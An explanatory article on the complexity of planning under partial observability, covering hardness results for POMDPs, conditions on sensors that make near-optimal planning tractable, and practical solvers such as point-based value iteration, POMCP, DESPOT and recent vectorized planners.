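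For any fixed set of axioms from which one can prove only true statements, some planning problems have no good plan, but this cannot be proved from those axioms. Otherwise, an algorithm could solve every problem by searching for a good plan and for a proof that none exists at the same time, since one of the two searches would always succeed. With stronger axioms, one can settle more problems, but never all of them.

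Fijalkow notes that a polynomial-time algorithm can determine whether two of these automata accept every word with the same probability. A computer can therefore quickly check whether two sealed machines give every plan the same chance of success, even when it has no way to tell whether any plan beats the threshold. For some restricted kinds of automata, such as leaktight automata, algorithms can also determine whether plans come arbitrarily close to certain success.

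## When is a nearly optimal plan easier to find?

A nearly optimal plan is usually good enough. The PSPACE-hardness proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis leaves open whether such plans are easier to find, because its hard instances can depend on tiny differences in cost. Later proofs show that guaranteeing a nearly optimal result is also PSPACE-hard for POMDPs in general. But if the planner's sensors are informative enough, nearly optimal plans are much easier to find, even in some problems where exact planning remains PSPACE-hard.

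### Why a margin of error does not help in general

Lusena and colleagues call a plan an ε-approximation if its expected reward is at least 1 − ε times the best possible, so a plan with ε = 0.99 needs only a hundredth of the best reward. They proved that even for ε = 0.99, no polynomial-time algorithm can find such a plan for every blind planning problem unless P = NP. With partial observations, no polynomial-time algorithm can even estimate the best reward to within the same factor unless P = PSPACE.

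The proof for blind planners starts from the familiar construction in which chance picks a hidden clause and the planner sets the variables one at a time. If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, the planner can always satisfy the hidden clause. Otherwise, with 100 clauses, it succeeds with probability at most 0.99. An algorithm allowed to lose 1% of the best reward might not distinguish these cases, so Lusena and colleagues make the planner repeat the task 10,000 times, with a new random clause each time, and give a reward of 1 only if it succeeds every time. The best expected reward is then either 1 or at most 0.99^10,000, which is about 2 × 10^−44. Any algorithm that comes within a fixed factor of the best reward can distinguish these cases and therefore determine whether the formula has a solution.

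Repetition alone does not work for formulas that alternate between "there is" and "for all". A false formula may cause a failure with a probability of only 9 × 10^−15, so the POMDP would need more than 10^14 repetitions. Lusena and colleagues instead use Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem. It implies that one can quickly convert any problem in PSPACE into a game in which a player sets some variables, coin flips set the others, and the player can win either almost every time or hardly ever.

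The POMDP then has to check a complete assignment, but it has too few states to store one. The planner must state the variables' values as the POMDP goes through the clauses, and the POMDP stores the value of only one variable, which is chosen at random and hidden from the planner. If the planner misstates that value, it gets no reward in this round or any later one. Misstating values can therefore increase the reward for a while, but the total gain is at most twice the number of variables. Suppose there are 50 variables and 1,000 rounds, and the game's error probability is 1/1,024. The best expected total is above 999 if the player can almost always win, and below 101 if not.

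A planner might instead accept a fixed additive error, such as a plan within 0.1 of the best. If rewards have no upper limit, this is no easier, because multiplying every reward by a million leaves the best plan unchanged and makes an error of 0.1 a million times smaller relative to the rewards. That argument fails if the total reward can't exceed 1, but the recital game still shows that the problem is hard. Its maximum total is 2,000, and after dividing all rewards by 2,000, the best value is either more than 0.49 or less than 0.06. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, credit Lusena and colleagues and two earlier papers with showing that the problem remains PSPACE-hard when a constant additive error is allowed.

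Good plans may also be too long to write down. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that some POMDPs probably have no optimal controller that is both small and fast. Golowich and colleagues extended this to nearly optimal policies. They showed that for some POMDPs, no such policy has a description of even quasipolynomial length, such as n^(log n), unless the exponential counterpart of the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

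As Lusena and colleagues point out, a fast algorithm may still come close to the best plan on many POMDPs.

### Plans with little memory

A planner can look for the best plan of a simple kind instead of accepting a worse result. A finite-state controller has a fixed number of memory states and chooses its next action from its memory state and the latest observation. For a fixed number of steps, Bovy and colleagues show that finding the best such controller is NP-complete, compared with PSPACE-complete for unrestricted policies. A POMDP with 100 states and a controller with four memory states together form a POMDP with 400 states, in which the planner sees the memory state. With ten observations and 100 steps, the controller consists of two tables of 4,000 entries each, one for actions and one for changes of memory state, which an algorithm can check quickly.

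This lowers the problem's complexity class but does not make it tractable. Lusena and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a memoryless policy at least as good as the average memoryless policy. In their hard instances, each policy earns either 1 or 0, so if any policy earns 1, the average is above 0 and only optimal policies reach it.

Golowich and colleagues note that a memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory. But a single bit of memory is enough for an optimal policy in McCallum's maze, a standard test problem that Lusena and colleagues mention.

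Limited memory matters more when there is no deadline. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) compares the two cases.

| Can the planner reach its goal… | Any policy | Fixed amount of memory |
|---|---|---|
| with probability 1? | EXP-complete | NP-complete |
| with probability as close to 1 as one likes? | Undecidable | NP-complete |
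| with at least a given probability? | Undecidable | Complete for the existential theory of the reals |

The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Its complexity class lies between NP and PSPACE. It comes up here because a controller with little memory may have to choose its actions at random, and the best probabilities are unknowns the planner has to solve for.

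An example from Asadi and colleagues shows why. A blind planner can either wait or commit. Waiting moves the process from its start to a ready state with, say, probability 1/2, and otherwise changes nothing. Committing reaches the goal from the ready state but fails permanently from the start. A planner that can count can wait ten times and then commit, succeeding with probability 1,023/1,024. A planner without memory can't count, but it can commit with a small probability p at every step. It succeeds with probability (1 − p)/(1 + p), which is about 0.98 for p = 0.01. This approaches 1 as p shrinks, but at p = 0 the planner waits forever.

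To decide whether a memoryless planner can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1, an algorithm only needs to rank the actions by how often the planner should take them. In this example, waiting ranks first and committing second. The problem is in NP because a ranking is short and quick to check. To decide whether the planner can succeed with probability at least 0.98, an algorithm needs the action probabilities themselves.

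More memory can even make planning easier. Bovy and colleagues consider a blind planner that faces one of n possible environments and must maximize the reward it can guarantee in all of them. Its best policy is to pick one of at most n action sequences at random. A controller with n memory states can store which sequence it picked, and finding the best such controller is NP-complete. If the controller is limited to a fixed fraction of n memory states, such as half, the problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals.

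### Few reachable beliefs

A POMDP has infinitely many belief states, but similar beliefs have similar values. Dobson and colleagues measure the distance between two beliefs by summing the differences in probability over all states. If rewards are between 0 and 1 at each of H steps, the best achievable total rewards from two beliefs at distance δ differ by at most Hδ. The planner can therefore work with a limited set of representative beliefs, as long as every belief it might reach is close to one of them. The covering number is the smallest number of representatives needed. Hsu, Lee and Rong (2007), whose work Dobson and colleagues summarise, showed that near-optimal planning is efficient if this number is small.

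The depot problem with eight sites and a 0.65 sensor shows how much this can save. After 100 readings there are about 26 billion possible belief states. A site's probability is smaller by a factor of 13 for each reading it trails the leading site, so sites two or more readings behind have little probability. If the planner treats these as impossible, each remaining site is either level with the leader or one reading behind, which leaves 3^8 − 2^8 = 6,305 patterns. Even after a million readings, every belief the planner can reach is within a distance of 0.08 of one of these patterns.

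The covering number still grows exponentially with the number of sites, because the readings can leave any group of sites tied for the lead. The same method gives about 43 million patterns for 16 sites. Most of these patterns are very unlikely to arise, but the covering number counts every reachable belief equally.

Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko found a simpler condition in 1996. They assumed that each state always produces the same observation and that each observation fits at most m states. If m is 3, a belief has at most three nonzero probabilities, so a grid with steps of 0.05 needs only 231 points for each observation. With 1,000 observations, the grid has 231,000 points, regardless of the horizon. For any fixed m, near-optimal planning takes polynomial time. Golowich and colleagues consider the condition rather stringent because it excludes any sensor that sometimes fails at random.

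### Sensors that tell beliefs apart

Golowich and colleagues allow for noisy sensors. Their condition, γ-observability, compares two planners with different beliefs, b and b′, about the same process. Each can predict how likely every observation is. The sensor is γ-observable if, for all pairs of beliefs,

Σ_o |Pr(o | b) − Pr(o | b′)| ≥ γ × Σ_s |b(s) − b′(s)|

so planners who disagree about the state must also disagree, at least γ times as much, about what the sensor will show. The depot sensor satisfies this with γ = 0.6. It behaves as if it reported the true site with probability 0.6 and otherwise a random one of the eight, so its noise shrinks every difference between beliefs to 60% of its size. If every observation is the same, γ is 0. In the corridor with three identical squares, γ is also 0, because a planner who is sure of being in square 1 and one who is sure of square 2 expect to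 see the same thing.

The sensor must distinguish between different beliefs about the state, not just between single states. Suppose it shows A or B in state 1, C or D in state 2, A or C in state 3, and B or D in state 4, each with probability 1/2. Any two of these states produce different distributions of readings. But a planner who thinks the state is 1 or 2, with equal probability, and one who thinks it is 3 or 4, with equal probability, both expect A, B, C and D with probability 1/4 each, so no reading can show which planner is right.

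Under γ-observability, old history stops mattering. Suppose one planner has tracked the process correctly from the start, while another has just lost its records and considers every state equally likely. From then on, both see the same actions and observations. When the state changes, their beliefs can't move further apart, because both apply the same transition probabilities. Each observation brings their beliefs closer on average. The expected reduction in the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their beliefs, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, is exactly the divergence between their predictions of that observation. Observability ensures that these predictions differ as long as the beliefs do.

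Golowich and colleagues prove that after t steps, the expected distance between the two beliefs is at most (1 − γ⁴)^t × S, where S is the number of states. For eight sites and γ = 0.6, this bound falls below 0.01 after 49 steps, whatever the first planner believed and however the depot moves. For γ = 0.1, it takes about 66,800 steps to fall that low.

The planner can therefore discard everything except its most recent actions and observations, and treat each possible recent history as a state of an ordinary MDP. With O observations, A actions, a horizon of H and a permitted loss of ε, the running time is

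H × (OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴)

for some constant C. If all the quantities that describe the problem are at most K and γ is fixed, this is roughly K^(log K), which theorists call quasipolynomial. For K = 1,024, K^(log K) is 2^100, or about 10^30, while 2^K is about 10^308.

The running time now grows much more slowly, but the algorithm is still impractical. In the depot problem, with eight observations and nine actions, there are about 10^91 possible histories of 49 steps. The theorem is valuable because it assumes nothing about how the state changes. Golowich and colleagues argue that this is the right place to be flexible, because engineers can often add or improve sensors but can seldom change how the system behaves. They write that before their work, even the case of a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise was unresolved.

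They also gave a lower bound that nearly matches the algorithm. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no algorithm for observable POMDPs can have an exponent that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the problem's size, so none runs in polynomial time. The 2026 refutation of that hypothesis removes the support for this bound and for a result by Golowich and colleagues that planning remains hard if the sensor only tells single states apart.

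The refutation does not provide a faster planning algorithm, though. To prove a bound of the form K^(log K) from the hardness of 3-SAT, a reduction has to encode a formula with n variables as a POMDP of size about 2^√n. A polynomial-time algorithm for observable POMDPs would then solve 3-SAT in 2^O(√n) time. An algorithm can be much slower than this and still refute the hypothesis. Whether observable POMDPs have a polynomial-time algorithm is therefore an open question again.

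### Guesses that are sometimes right

In November 2026, Dobson and colleagues replaced observability with a weaker condition. A sensor is ρ-decodable if some rule, possibly a random one, can guess the state from a single reading and be right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state. The depot sensor is 0.65-decodable, since the planner can guess the site the sensor reports. In the corridor with three identical squares, the planner can guess one of the three at random when it doesn't see the goal, which makes the sensor 1/3-decodable although γ is 0. Any sensor whose readings each fit at most m states is 1/m-decodable for the same reason, so the condition also covers the problems that Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko studied.

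Suppose ρ is 0.2, so the guess may be wrong four times out of five. The chance that 21 guesses in a row are wrong is at most 0.8^21, or about 0.9%. The simpler estimate ln(1/δ)/ρ, with δ = 0.01, gives about 23 steps for at least one guess to be right with probability 99%. If the planner knew which guess was right, it could ignore everything before that step, because knowing the state at one moment makes all earlier history irrelevant.

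The planner does not know which guess was right, so it keeps track of the possibilities. Suppose the last right guess came q steps ago. The planner then knows what the state was at that time, and can work out from the actions and observations since then how probable each state is now. Call the resulting belief b_q. The planner's actual belief is a weighted average,

b(s) = Σ_q w_q × b_q(s)

where w_q is the probability that the last right guess came q steps ago. If the planner considers at most L steps, it needs only the last L actions and observations and about L weights, which it can round to a grid. The rounded weights and the recent history form the states of a finite MDP.

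Old history can still matter here, unlike in observable POMDPs. For example, a sensor might always name the right pair of neighbouring sites, such as 1 and 2, but never show which of the two holds the depot. Guessing between the two at random makes the problem 1/2-decodable. If the depot never moves, a planner who initially thought site 1 nine times as likely as site 2 will think so forever. The weighted average preserves this initial belief, because the weights of the guesses that named site 1 add up to 0.9.

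To guarantee a nearly optimal result over the whole horizon, the planner must make a long run of wrong guesses unlikely at every stage. The proof uses L = (2/ρ) × ln(4H²/ε). With ρ = 0.2, 1,000 steps and a permitted loss of 1 out of a possible total of almost 1,000, L is 153 steps. The running time is again quasipolynomial for any fixed ρ, with an exponent proportional to log(H/ε)/ρ. As with observability, even a short window allows too many histories for the method to be practical as it stands.

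Every γ-observable sensor is at least γ²/9-decodable, so the new theorem covers all the POMDPs that Golowich and colleagues handled, though their algorithm is faster when the horizon is long. The γ²/9 bound can be far below the true decodability. For the depot sensor, the bound is only 0.04, while the true value is 0.65. Decodability is also easier to check than observability. A linear program finds the best guessing rule and its ρ in polynomial time, whereas Dobson and colleagues prove that computing the best γ is NP-hard. OpenAI's ChatGPT suggested the main proof strategy for a related form of observability, and Dobson and colleagues generalised it to decodability.

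A planner with few observations fails both conditions once the number of states is large enough. γ can be above 0 only if there are at least as many observations as states. Decodability relaxes this requirement only by a constant factor, because ρ is at most the number of observations divided by the number of states. For a blind planner with S states, ρ is 1/S, which makes the guarantee exponential in S.

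### Sensors that occasionally reveal the state

When a planner has no deadline, a sensor that is usually vague but occasionally reveals the exact state can make an undecidable problem decidable. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies goals for endless runs, such as visiting a good state infinitely often or eventually avoiding a bad one forever. In general, no algorithm can determine whether a planner can achieve the second kind of goal with probability 1.

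They call a POMDP strongly revealing if every change of state has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state. One of their examples is a variant of the tiger problem, in which a planner must choose between two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. In the original problem, listening gives only a noisy hint of where the tiger is, so the planner can never be certain. In the variant, listening also has a small chance of revealing exactly where the tiger is, so a planner who keeps listening will find out with probability 1 and can then open the other door.

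For strongly revealing POMDPs, the planner only needs to know which states are possible, not how probable they are, so an algorithm can solve the problem as a finite MDP over sets of states. Belly and colleagues prove that deciding whether a planner can achieve a goal with probability 1 in these POMDPs is EXP-complete. Whether a planner can reach a goal with a given probability is undecidable for POMDPs in general, but decidable for revealing POMDPs, according to Bovy and colleagues.

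A weaker guarantee does not always suffice. In a weakly revealing POMDP, the planner is certain to learn the state infinitely often, but some states may never be revealed. Belly and colleagues describe one in which the planner plays infinitely many rounds, each starting from a known state. Every step it waits halves the chance that it is in the wrong state when it acts. The goal is to succeed infinitely often and fail only finitely often. If the planner waits ten steps in every round, it fails about once in 1,024 rounds, and so fails infinitely often. If it waits one step in round 1, two in round 2 and so on, the expected number of failures is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so with probability 1 the failures eventually stop.

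The set of possible states is the same after one step of waiting as after a hundred, so an algorithm that tracks only this set misses the winning plan. Belly and colleagues prove that the problem is undecidable for these combined goals but decidable for simpler ones, such as requiring only that the plan succeed infinitely often. The wait for a revelation can also be extremely long. In one of their weakly revealing POMDPs with n + 2 states, it lasts at least 2^n − 1 steps, which is more than a million for 22 states.

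The algorithm can also sometimes show that no plan achieves the goal with probability 1 in a POMDP that reveals nothing about the state. One adds an imaginary signal that occasionally reveals the state, then runs the algorithm on the modified problem. The signal can only help the planner, so if even with the signal no plan achieves the goal with probability 1, none does without it. If such a plan does exist with the signal, the original problem remains unresolved.

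Occasionally revealing the state does not make exact planning with a deadline easier in the worst case. Bovy and colleagues proved in October 2026 that the problem remains PSPACE-hard even if the sensor reveals the state half the time, because a perfect plan must also work when the state stays hidden throughout.

Planning is easier if a small loss is acceptable. A sensor that reveals the state half the time is at least 1/2-decodable, so the algorithm by Dobson and colleagues finds a nearly optimal plan in quasipolynomial time. Finding an exactly optimal plan with such a sensor takes longer in the worst case, unless every problem in PSPACE has a quasipolynomial algorithm.

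### Blind planners in systems that forget

Blind planners have no sensors to correct their beliefs, but the effect of the starting state may fade as they act. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* defines a blind MDP as ergodic if any long enough sequence of actions leads to almost the same state probabilities from every starting state. An algorithm can approximate the best long-run average reward in these problems to any precision. For blind MDPs in general, even approximating it is undecidable.

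The sealed machine with six buttons and seven states is ergodic. Each press has a 99% chance of sending it to a random state, so only 1% of the past's influence remains after one press and 0.01% after two. The last two buttons are therefore enough to estimate the expected reward at any step to within 0.0001. There are 36 such pairs, so the planner can treat the machine as an MDP with 36 states and find the best repeating pattern of presses. The paper's algorithm likewise replaces the infinite set of beliefs with a finite MDP, though the paper does not examine how long this takes.

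The exact question remains undecidable for ergodic blind MDPs, including the sealed machine. In the sealed machine, as in any process that quickly loses all trace of its past, the effects of the planner's earlier actions soon disappear, so planning far ahead gains very little.

### When variables describe the states

The running times in this section depend on the numbers of states, observations and actions, but a compact description with n yes-or-no variables has 2^n states. An algorithm that is quasipolynomial in the number of states is therefore exponential in the number of variables. With 20 variables, K is at least 2^20, so K^(log K) is at least 2^400, or about 10^120.

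Lusena and colleagues proved that when the problem is described compactly, coming within a fixed amount of the best reward is EXP-hard, even if the planner sees the whole state. Their proof uses rewards so large that the fixed amount is a tiny fraction of the total, so it does not rule out a fast algorithm that always gets, say, 99% of the best reward.

The conditions on sensors also become harder to meet as variables are added. Suppose each variable has its own sensor, which is right with probability 0.9. With 20 variables, a planner that guesses the whole state from one set of readings is right with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12, and 36 steps are enough for a 99% chance of at least one correct guess. With 100 variables, the probability falls to about 0.00003, and the planner needs about 173,000 steps. Observability declines even faster, since γ is at most 0.8^n with n variables. If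 some variables have no sensor, as when an opponent hides part of a position, the guess is right even less often. A planner with 1,000 possible observations and 20 variables can't have a ρ above 0.001.

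## How do working planners cope with problems that are hard in theory?

Most working planners compute a good plan instead of the best one, and concentrate on the situations that are likely to arise. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2000) reported that exact methods worked only on relatively simple problems. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011) put the limit at a few dozen states. Tracking beliefs was much easier than choosing actions, since robots could already update beliefs over a million states in real time.

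### Planning for a sample of beliefs

An exact method has to find every plan that is best at some belief, and there may be an enormous number of them. Point-based value iteration, the method of Pineau and colleagues, chooses a sample of beliefs and keeps at most one plan for each. It works backwards from the last step. To extend its plans by one step, it does the following at each sampled belief:

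1. For every action and observation, it finds the stored plan that does best at the belief they would lead to.
2. For every action, it joins these plans into a tree that starts with that action and branches on the observation.
3. It keeps the tree with the highest value at the sampled belief and discards the rest.

With 100 sampled beliefs, there are never more than 100 plans, and each round takes polynomial time.

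The value of each plan is a linear function of the belief, so a plan made for one belief can be evaluated at any other. In the earlier example, the depot is at one of two sites and the sensor is right with probability 0.8. If the sample contains only the beliefs 0.5 and 0.9 in site 1, the planner has two plans. It can follow the reading, which is best at 0.5, or go straight to site 1, which is best at 0.9. If its belief in site 1 later falls to 0.1, it follows the reading and succeeds with probability 0.8, although going straight to site 2 would succeed with probability 0.9. Adding 0.1 to the sample would give the planner that better plan.

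Pineau and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated value is at most

(R_max − R_min) × δ / (1 − γ)²

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for one step, γ is the discount factor and δ is the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest sampled one. The proof assumes that the planner has a correct model with finitely many states, actions and observations. The guarantee is weak unless the sample is very dense. With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.95, the largest possible total is 20. To keep the error below 2, every reachable belief must be within 0.005 of a sampled one. For eight sites, a regular grid that fine has about 4 × 10^16 points. In practice, the algorithm did well with very few sampled beliefs, sometimes fewer than there were states, so the theorem explains little of its success.

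The choice of beliefs strongly affects performance. Sampling evenly from all possible beliefs works reasonably well for problems with fewer than 20 states but poorly for those with 100 or more. Pineau and colleagues therefore simulate actions and observations from the starting belief, and add the reachable beliefs that should reduce the error bound most. This let them handle problems with about a thousand states, roughly ten times as many as traditional methods could.

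Later point-based planners also calculate how much better the best plan could be than the one they have found. *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (Smith and Simmons, 2012) describes one that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best value and uses the gap between them to decide where to search next. It can tolerate larger errors at beliefs far in the future because discounting shrinks their effect. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, for example, an error 50 steps ahead counts for less than 8% of its original size.

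A related program, SARSOP, is still the usual standard for small and moderate problems, according to *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025). But it needs explicit tables of probabilities, which aren't feasible for very large problems. The paper's own planner, which needs only a simulator, was tested on seven benchmarks and came close to SARSOP on the small and moderate ones. On the large ones, except Laser Tag, it was the only planner working entirely in advance that could compete with online planners.

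### Searching from the current belief

An online planner chooses one action, observes the result and plans again from its new belief. It never has to prepare for beliefs that don't arise. In 2010, Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, introduced an online planner called POMCP, which chooses each action by running many simulations:

1. It draws a state at random from the current belief.
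2. It simulates actions and observations from that state, following a tree of the histories it has already tried.
3. When it reaches a history that is not in the tree, it adds it and finishes the simulation with a simple rule, such as acting at random.
4. It uses the total reward to update the average for each action taken along the way.

When time runs out, POMCP takes the action with the highest average return. It then keeps only the part of the search tree that matches that action and the actual observation that follows.

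The planner also has to give actions that did badly at first another chance. Within the tree, it chooses the action with the highest value of

average reward + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of simulations that have reached this history, n is the number that then tried the action, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. An action with an average of 0.65 after 90 tries scores about 0.88, while one with an average of 0.5 after 10 tries scores about 1.18. The next simulation therefore tries the second action.

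In the depot problem with eight sites, the depot is at site 3 in about 65% of the simulations that start with a reading indicating site 3, so sending the patrol there gets an average reward of about 0.65. The planner estimates the value of the reading from this average, without using Bayes' rule or listing the states.

Sampling works even with enormous numbers of states. Estimating a fixed plan's chance of success with a standard error of at most 0.01 takes 2,500 simulations, whether the problem has eight states or 10^56. Silver and Veness tested POMCP on a version of Battleship with about 10^18 states and a partially observable version of Pac-Man with about 10^56. POMCP did well on both with no prior knowledge beyond the simulator.

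POMCP stores its belief as a list of sampled states. After a real action and observation, it simulates that action from states on the list and keeps the new states whose simulated observation matches the real one. In the depot problem, a reading matches one time in eight at first, so collecting 1,000 new states takes about 8,000 simulations. If the real observation had a probability of one in a billion, a million simulations would probably produce no match, and the planner would have no belief to continue from. Silver and Veness reduce this risk by adding artificial noise to existing samples.

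Silver and Veness prove that, for any finite horizon, POMCP's estimated values converge to the best achievable ones as the number of simulations grows, provided the simulations start from the true belief. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a practical number of simulations is enough. Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016) point out in *DESPOT* that POMCP can be too greedy and that its worst-case running time grows like a tower of exponentials.

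Sampling planners miss the tiny differences on which some hardness proofs depend. In one POMDP built from a logical formula, a flawed plan failed with a probability of about 9 × 10^−15. Such a plan would almost certainly succeed in all of 100,000 simulations, but choosing it would barely lower the expected reward. In the hard problems of Lusena and colleagues, however, a good plan has a much higher expected reward than a bad one. Sampling can evaluate a plan in those problems, but it can't quickly find the rare good ones among exponentially many candidates.

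### Fixing the luck in advance

DESPOT, a planner by Ye and colleagues, samples a fixed set of scenarios before it searches. Each scenario consists of a starting state and a series of random numbers that determine every chance event, so each sequence of actions has a single outcome within a scenario. The planner looks for a policy that does well on average over the sampled scenarios.

Planning over only K scenarios reduces the number of observations to consider. For A actions, Z observations and D steps, a full search tree has on the order of A^D × Z^D nodes, while a tree for K scenarios has on the order of A^D × K. With the nine actions and eight observations of the depot problem, ten steps give about 4 × 10^18 nodes for the full tree and 2 × 10^12 for 500 scenarios. The second number is still large, so DESPOT uses bounds on the rewards to search only the promising parts of the tree.

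DESPOT's policies can depend only on past actions and observations, so they must choose the same action in all scenarios that have the same history. If the planner could choose actions separately for each scenario, it would send the patrol straight to the depot in every one and estimate its chance of success as 1. That is impossible in reality, because the patrol has to act without knowing which scenario it is in.

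With few scenarios, a policy can still fit the sample too closely. Suppose that in one scenario the depot is at site 5 but the sensor indicates site 2, and no other scenario produces this reading. The best policy for the sample sends the patrol to site 5 whenever the sensor indicates site 2. In reality, this succeeds with probability 0.05, compared with 0.65 for going to site 2. Ye and colleagues reduce such errors by subtracting a penalty for the policy's size from its estimated value, so the planner adds a branch only if it raises the estimate by more than the added penalty.

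"DESPOT: Online POMDP Planning with Regularization" proves that if some near-optimal policy has size s, measured by the number of decision points in its tree, then on the order of s × ln(sAZ) sampled scenarios are enough for a near-optimal result, where A is the number of actions and Z the number of observations. The number of scenarios needed can be exponential in the worst case, because some POMDPs have no small near-optimal policy. In the paper's experiments, 500 scenarios were sometimes enough for very large problems, and the planner handled up to 10^56 states.

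### The solvers of 2025 and 2026

POMCP and DESPOT have trouble with large numbers of actions and long horizons. To find the best action, they have to try every one at each belief they expand. *Think Fast and Far* (Liang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing online planners tend to do poorly when they have to look more than about 15 steps ahead.

Several recent solvers change the objective to avoid this. They start from a reference policy, which chooses actions at random with given probabilities, and subtract a penalty from the reward for departing from it. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, divided by a constant η. The best value of a belief b is then

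V(b) = (1/η) × ln Σ_a π(a | b) exp(η Q(b, a))

where π(a | b) is the probability that the reference policy chooses action a, and Q(b, a) is the value of taking a and then continuing optimally under the new objective. The formula contains an average over actions instead of a maximum, so the planner can estimate it from a sample of actions.

Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0.5, and the reference policy chooses each half the time. With η = 2, the new policy takes the better action with probability 0.73, and the formula gives a value of 0.81. With η = 20, the probability is above 0.9999 and the value is 0.97. If the reference policy almost never takes the best action, the penalised solution may rarely take it either. *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (Kim and Kurniawati, 2025) reduces this problem by gradually updating the reference policy. Its loss bound depends on the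 average sampling error instead of the largest, so a single bad estimate does less harm. One of the paper's tests is a simulated helicopter emergency in Corsica that takes about 150 planning steps.

The averages also suit graphics processors, which carry out the same calculation on many numbers at once. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025) presents a solver called VOPP that runs up to 60,000 simulations in parallel on a laptop. The paper compares VOPP with POMCP, DESPOT and HyP-DESPOT (a parallel version of DESPOT) on two problems, with 200 trials per problem. In one, a robot crosses a map whose obstacles are only partly known. In the other, two robots with noisy sensors search 20 rocks for the good ones, choosing from 625 joint actions.

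| Solver | Robot reached its goal | Good rocks collected |
|---|---|---|
| VOPP | 94% | 90.0% |
| HyP-DESPOT | 77% | 60.5% |
| DESPOT | 75% | 33.4% |
| POMCP | 21% | 11.2% |

On the rock problem, VOPP scored higher with 0.05 seconds of planning per step than HyP-DESPOT did with one second. With 0.01 seconds per step, it also scored higher than DESPOT and POMCP did with ten seconds. These differences in planning time don't measure differences in computation, because DESPOT and POMCP used only the laptop's CPU. On a larger version with 50 rocks and 3,025 joint actions, VOPP collected 84% of the good rocks, while the available implementations of the other three planners crashed.

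Liang and colleagues' solver, ROP-RAS3, handles long horizons by treating a whole path as a single action. It draws a possible state from the belief and picks a useful destination, such as a landmark where the robot can find out its position. A fast motion planner then finds a path between them as if the state were known. In one of their mazes, the robot doesn't know which of two places it started from, and it needs at least 100 steps to reach the goal. With four directions to choose from, there are 4^100, or about 10^60, sequences of 100 moves. If the planner instead chooses among 20 paths of 25 steps each, there are only 20^4 = 160,000 combinations. However, the solver's simulated plans can't react to an observation partway along a path.

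The solver handled problems that required up to 3,000 steps of lookahead and had states described by up to 35 continuous numbers. Liang and colleagues report a higher success rate than competing methods on all seven simulated problems, in some cases several times as high. Following the motion planner's paths without planning for uncertainty worked less well as the problems became more complex. Their convergence theorem covers a simplified version of the algorithm and guarantees a near-optimal solution only to the penalised problem. The number of samples required depends on how many actions the planner samples, not on how many exist, but it still grows with search depth.

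### Turning a conformant problem into a classical one

A conformant plan must work in every possible case, however improbable, but a planner can exploit the structure of the problem to find one. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, by Hector Palacios and Hector Geffner, describes a method that translates a conformant problem into a classical one and gives it to an ordinary classical planner. The method applies when the only uncertainty is about the starting state and all actions are deterministic.

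The translation replaces each fact with conditional facts, such as "if the object started at site 1, it is now at site 3". The planner knows whether each conditional fact holds, even though it doesn't know where the object started. In their example, a robot has to move an object to site 3 from site 1 or site 2. Trying to pick up the object has no effect if the robot's hand is empty and the object is elsewhere. If the robot is already holding the object, it drops it. The plan has four actions:

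| Action | If the object started at site 1 | If the object started at site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | At site 1 | At site 2 |
| Pick up at site 1 | In the hand | At site 2 |
| Put down at site 3 | At site 3 | At site 2 |
| Pick up at site 2 | At site 3 | In the hand |
| Put down at site 3 | At site 3 | At site 3 |

The object is now at site 3 in both cases. The translation adds a "merge" action that turns the two conditional facts into the unconditional fact that the object is at site 3. Removing the merge from the classical plan leaves a conformant plan for the robot.

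A simple version of the translation treats every possible starting state as a separate case. If 20 packages could each be in either of two places, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 cases. But if the location of one package doesn't affect what happens to the others, the planner can consider each package separately, which takes only two cases per package, or 40 in all.

The width of a problem measures how many pieces of uncertainty, such as "the package is at A or B", the planner has to consider together. The width of a goal, or of a condition that an action requires, is the smallest number of pieces whose combinations cover all the uncertain facts that can influence it, directly or through a chain of effects. The width of the problem is the largest of these numbers. If each piece has two alternatives, a width of w means up to 2^w combinations for each goal or condition. With 20 packages, the width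 is 1 if they don't interact, but it can reach 20 if they all affect the same goal.

Sometimes a plan that works for a few starting states must also work for many others. Suppose at least one of 20 switches works, and pressing any working switch turns on a lamp permanently. There are 1,048,575 possible starting states, but a plan that succeeds in the 20 states with exactly one working switch succeeds in all of them, because additional working switches do no harm. This problem also has width 1.

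If the starting states are described in a suitable logical form, the translation for any fixed width has polynomial size and preserves every conformant plan. Fixing the width therefore lowers the problem's complexity from EXPSPACE to PSPACE, the class of classical planning. Because EXPSPACE is larger than PSPACE, the width must grow without limit in Rintanen's hard problems with a hidden tape cell.

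Palacios and Geffner calculated the width of 15 standard families of test problems. Ten have width 1, whatever the size of the instance. In two families, the width is the number of objects the robot has to collect. In the other three, which involve block stacking, sorting, and binary addition, the width is the number of unknown facts.

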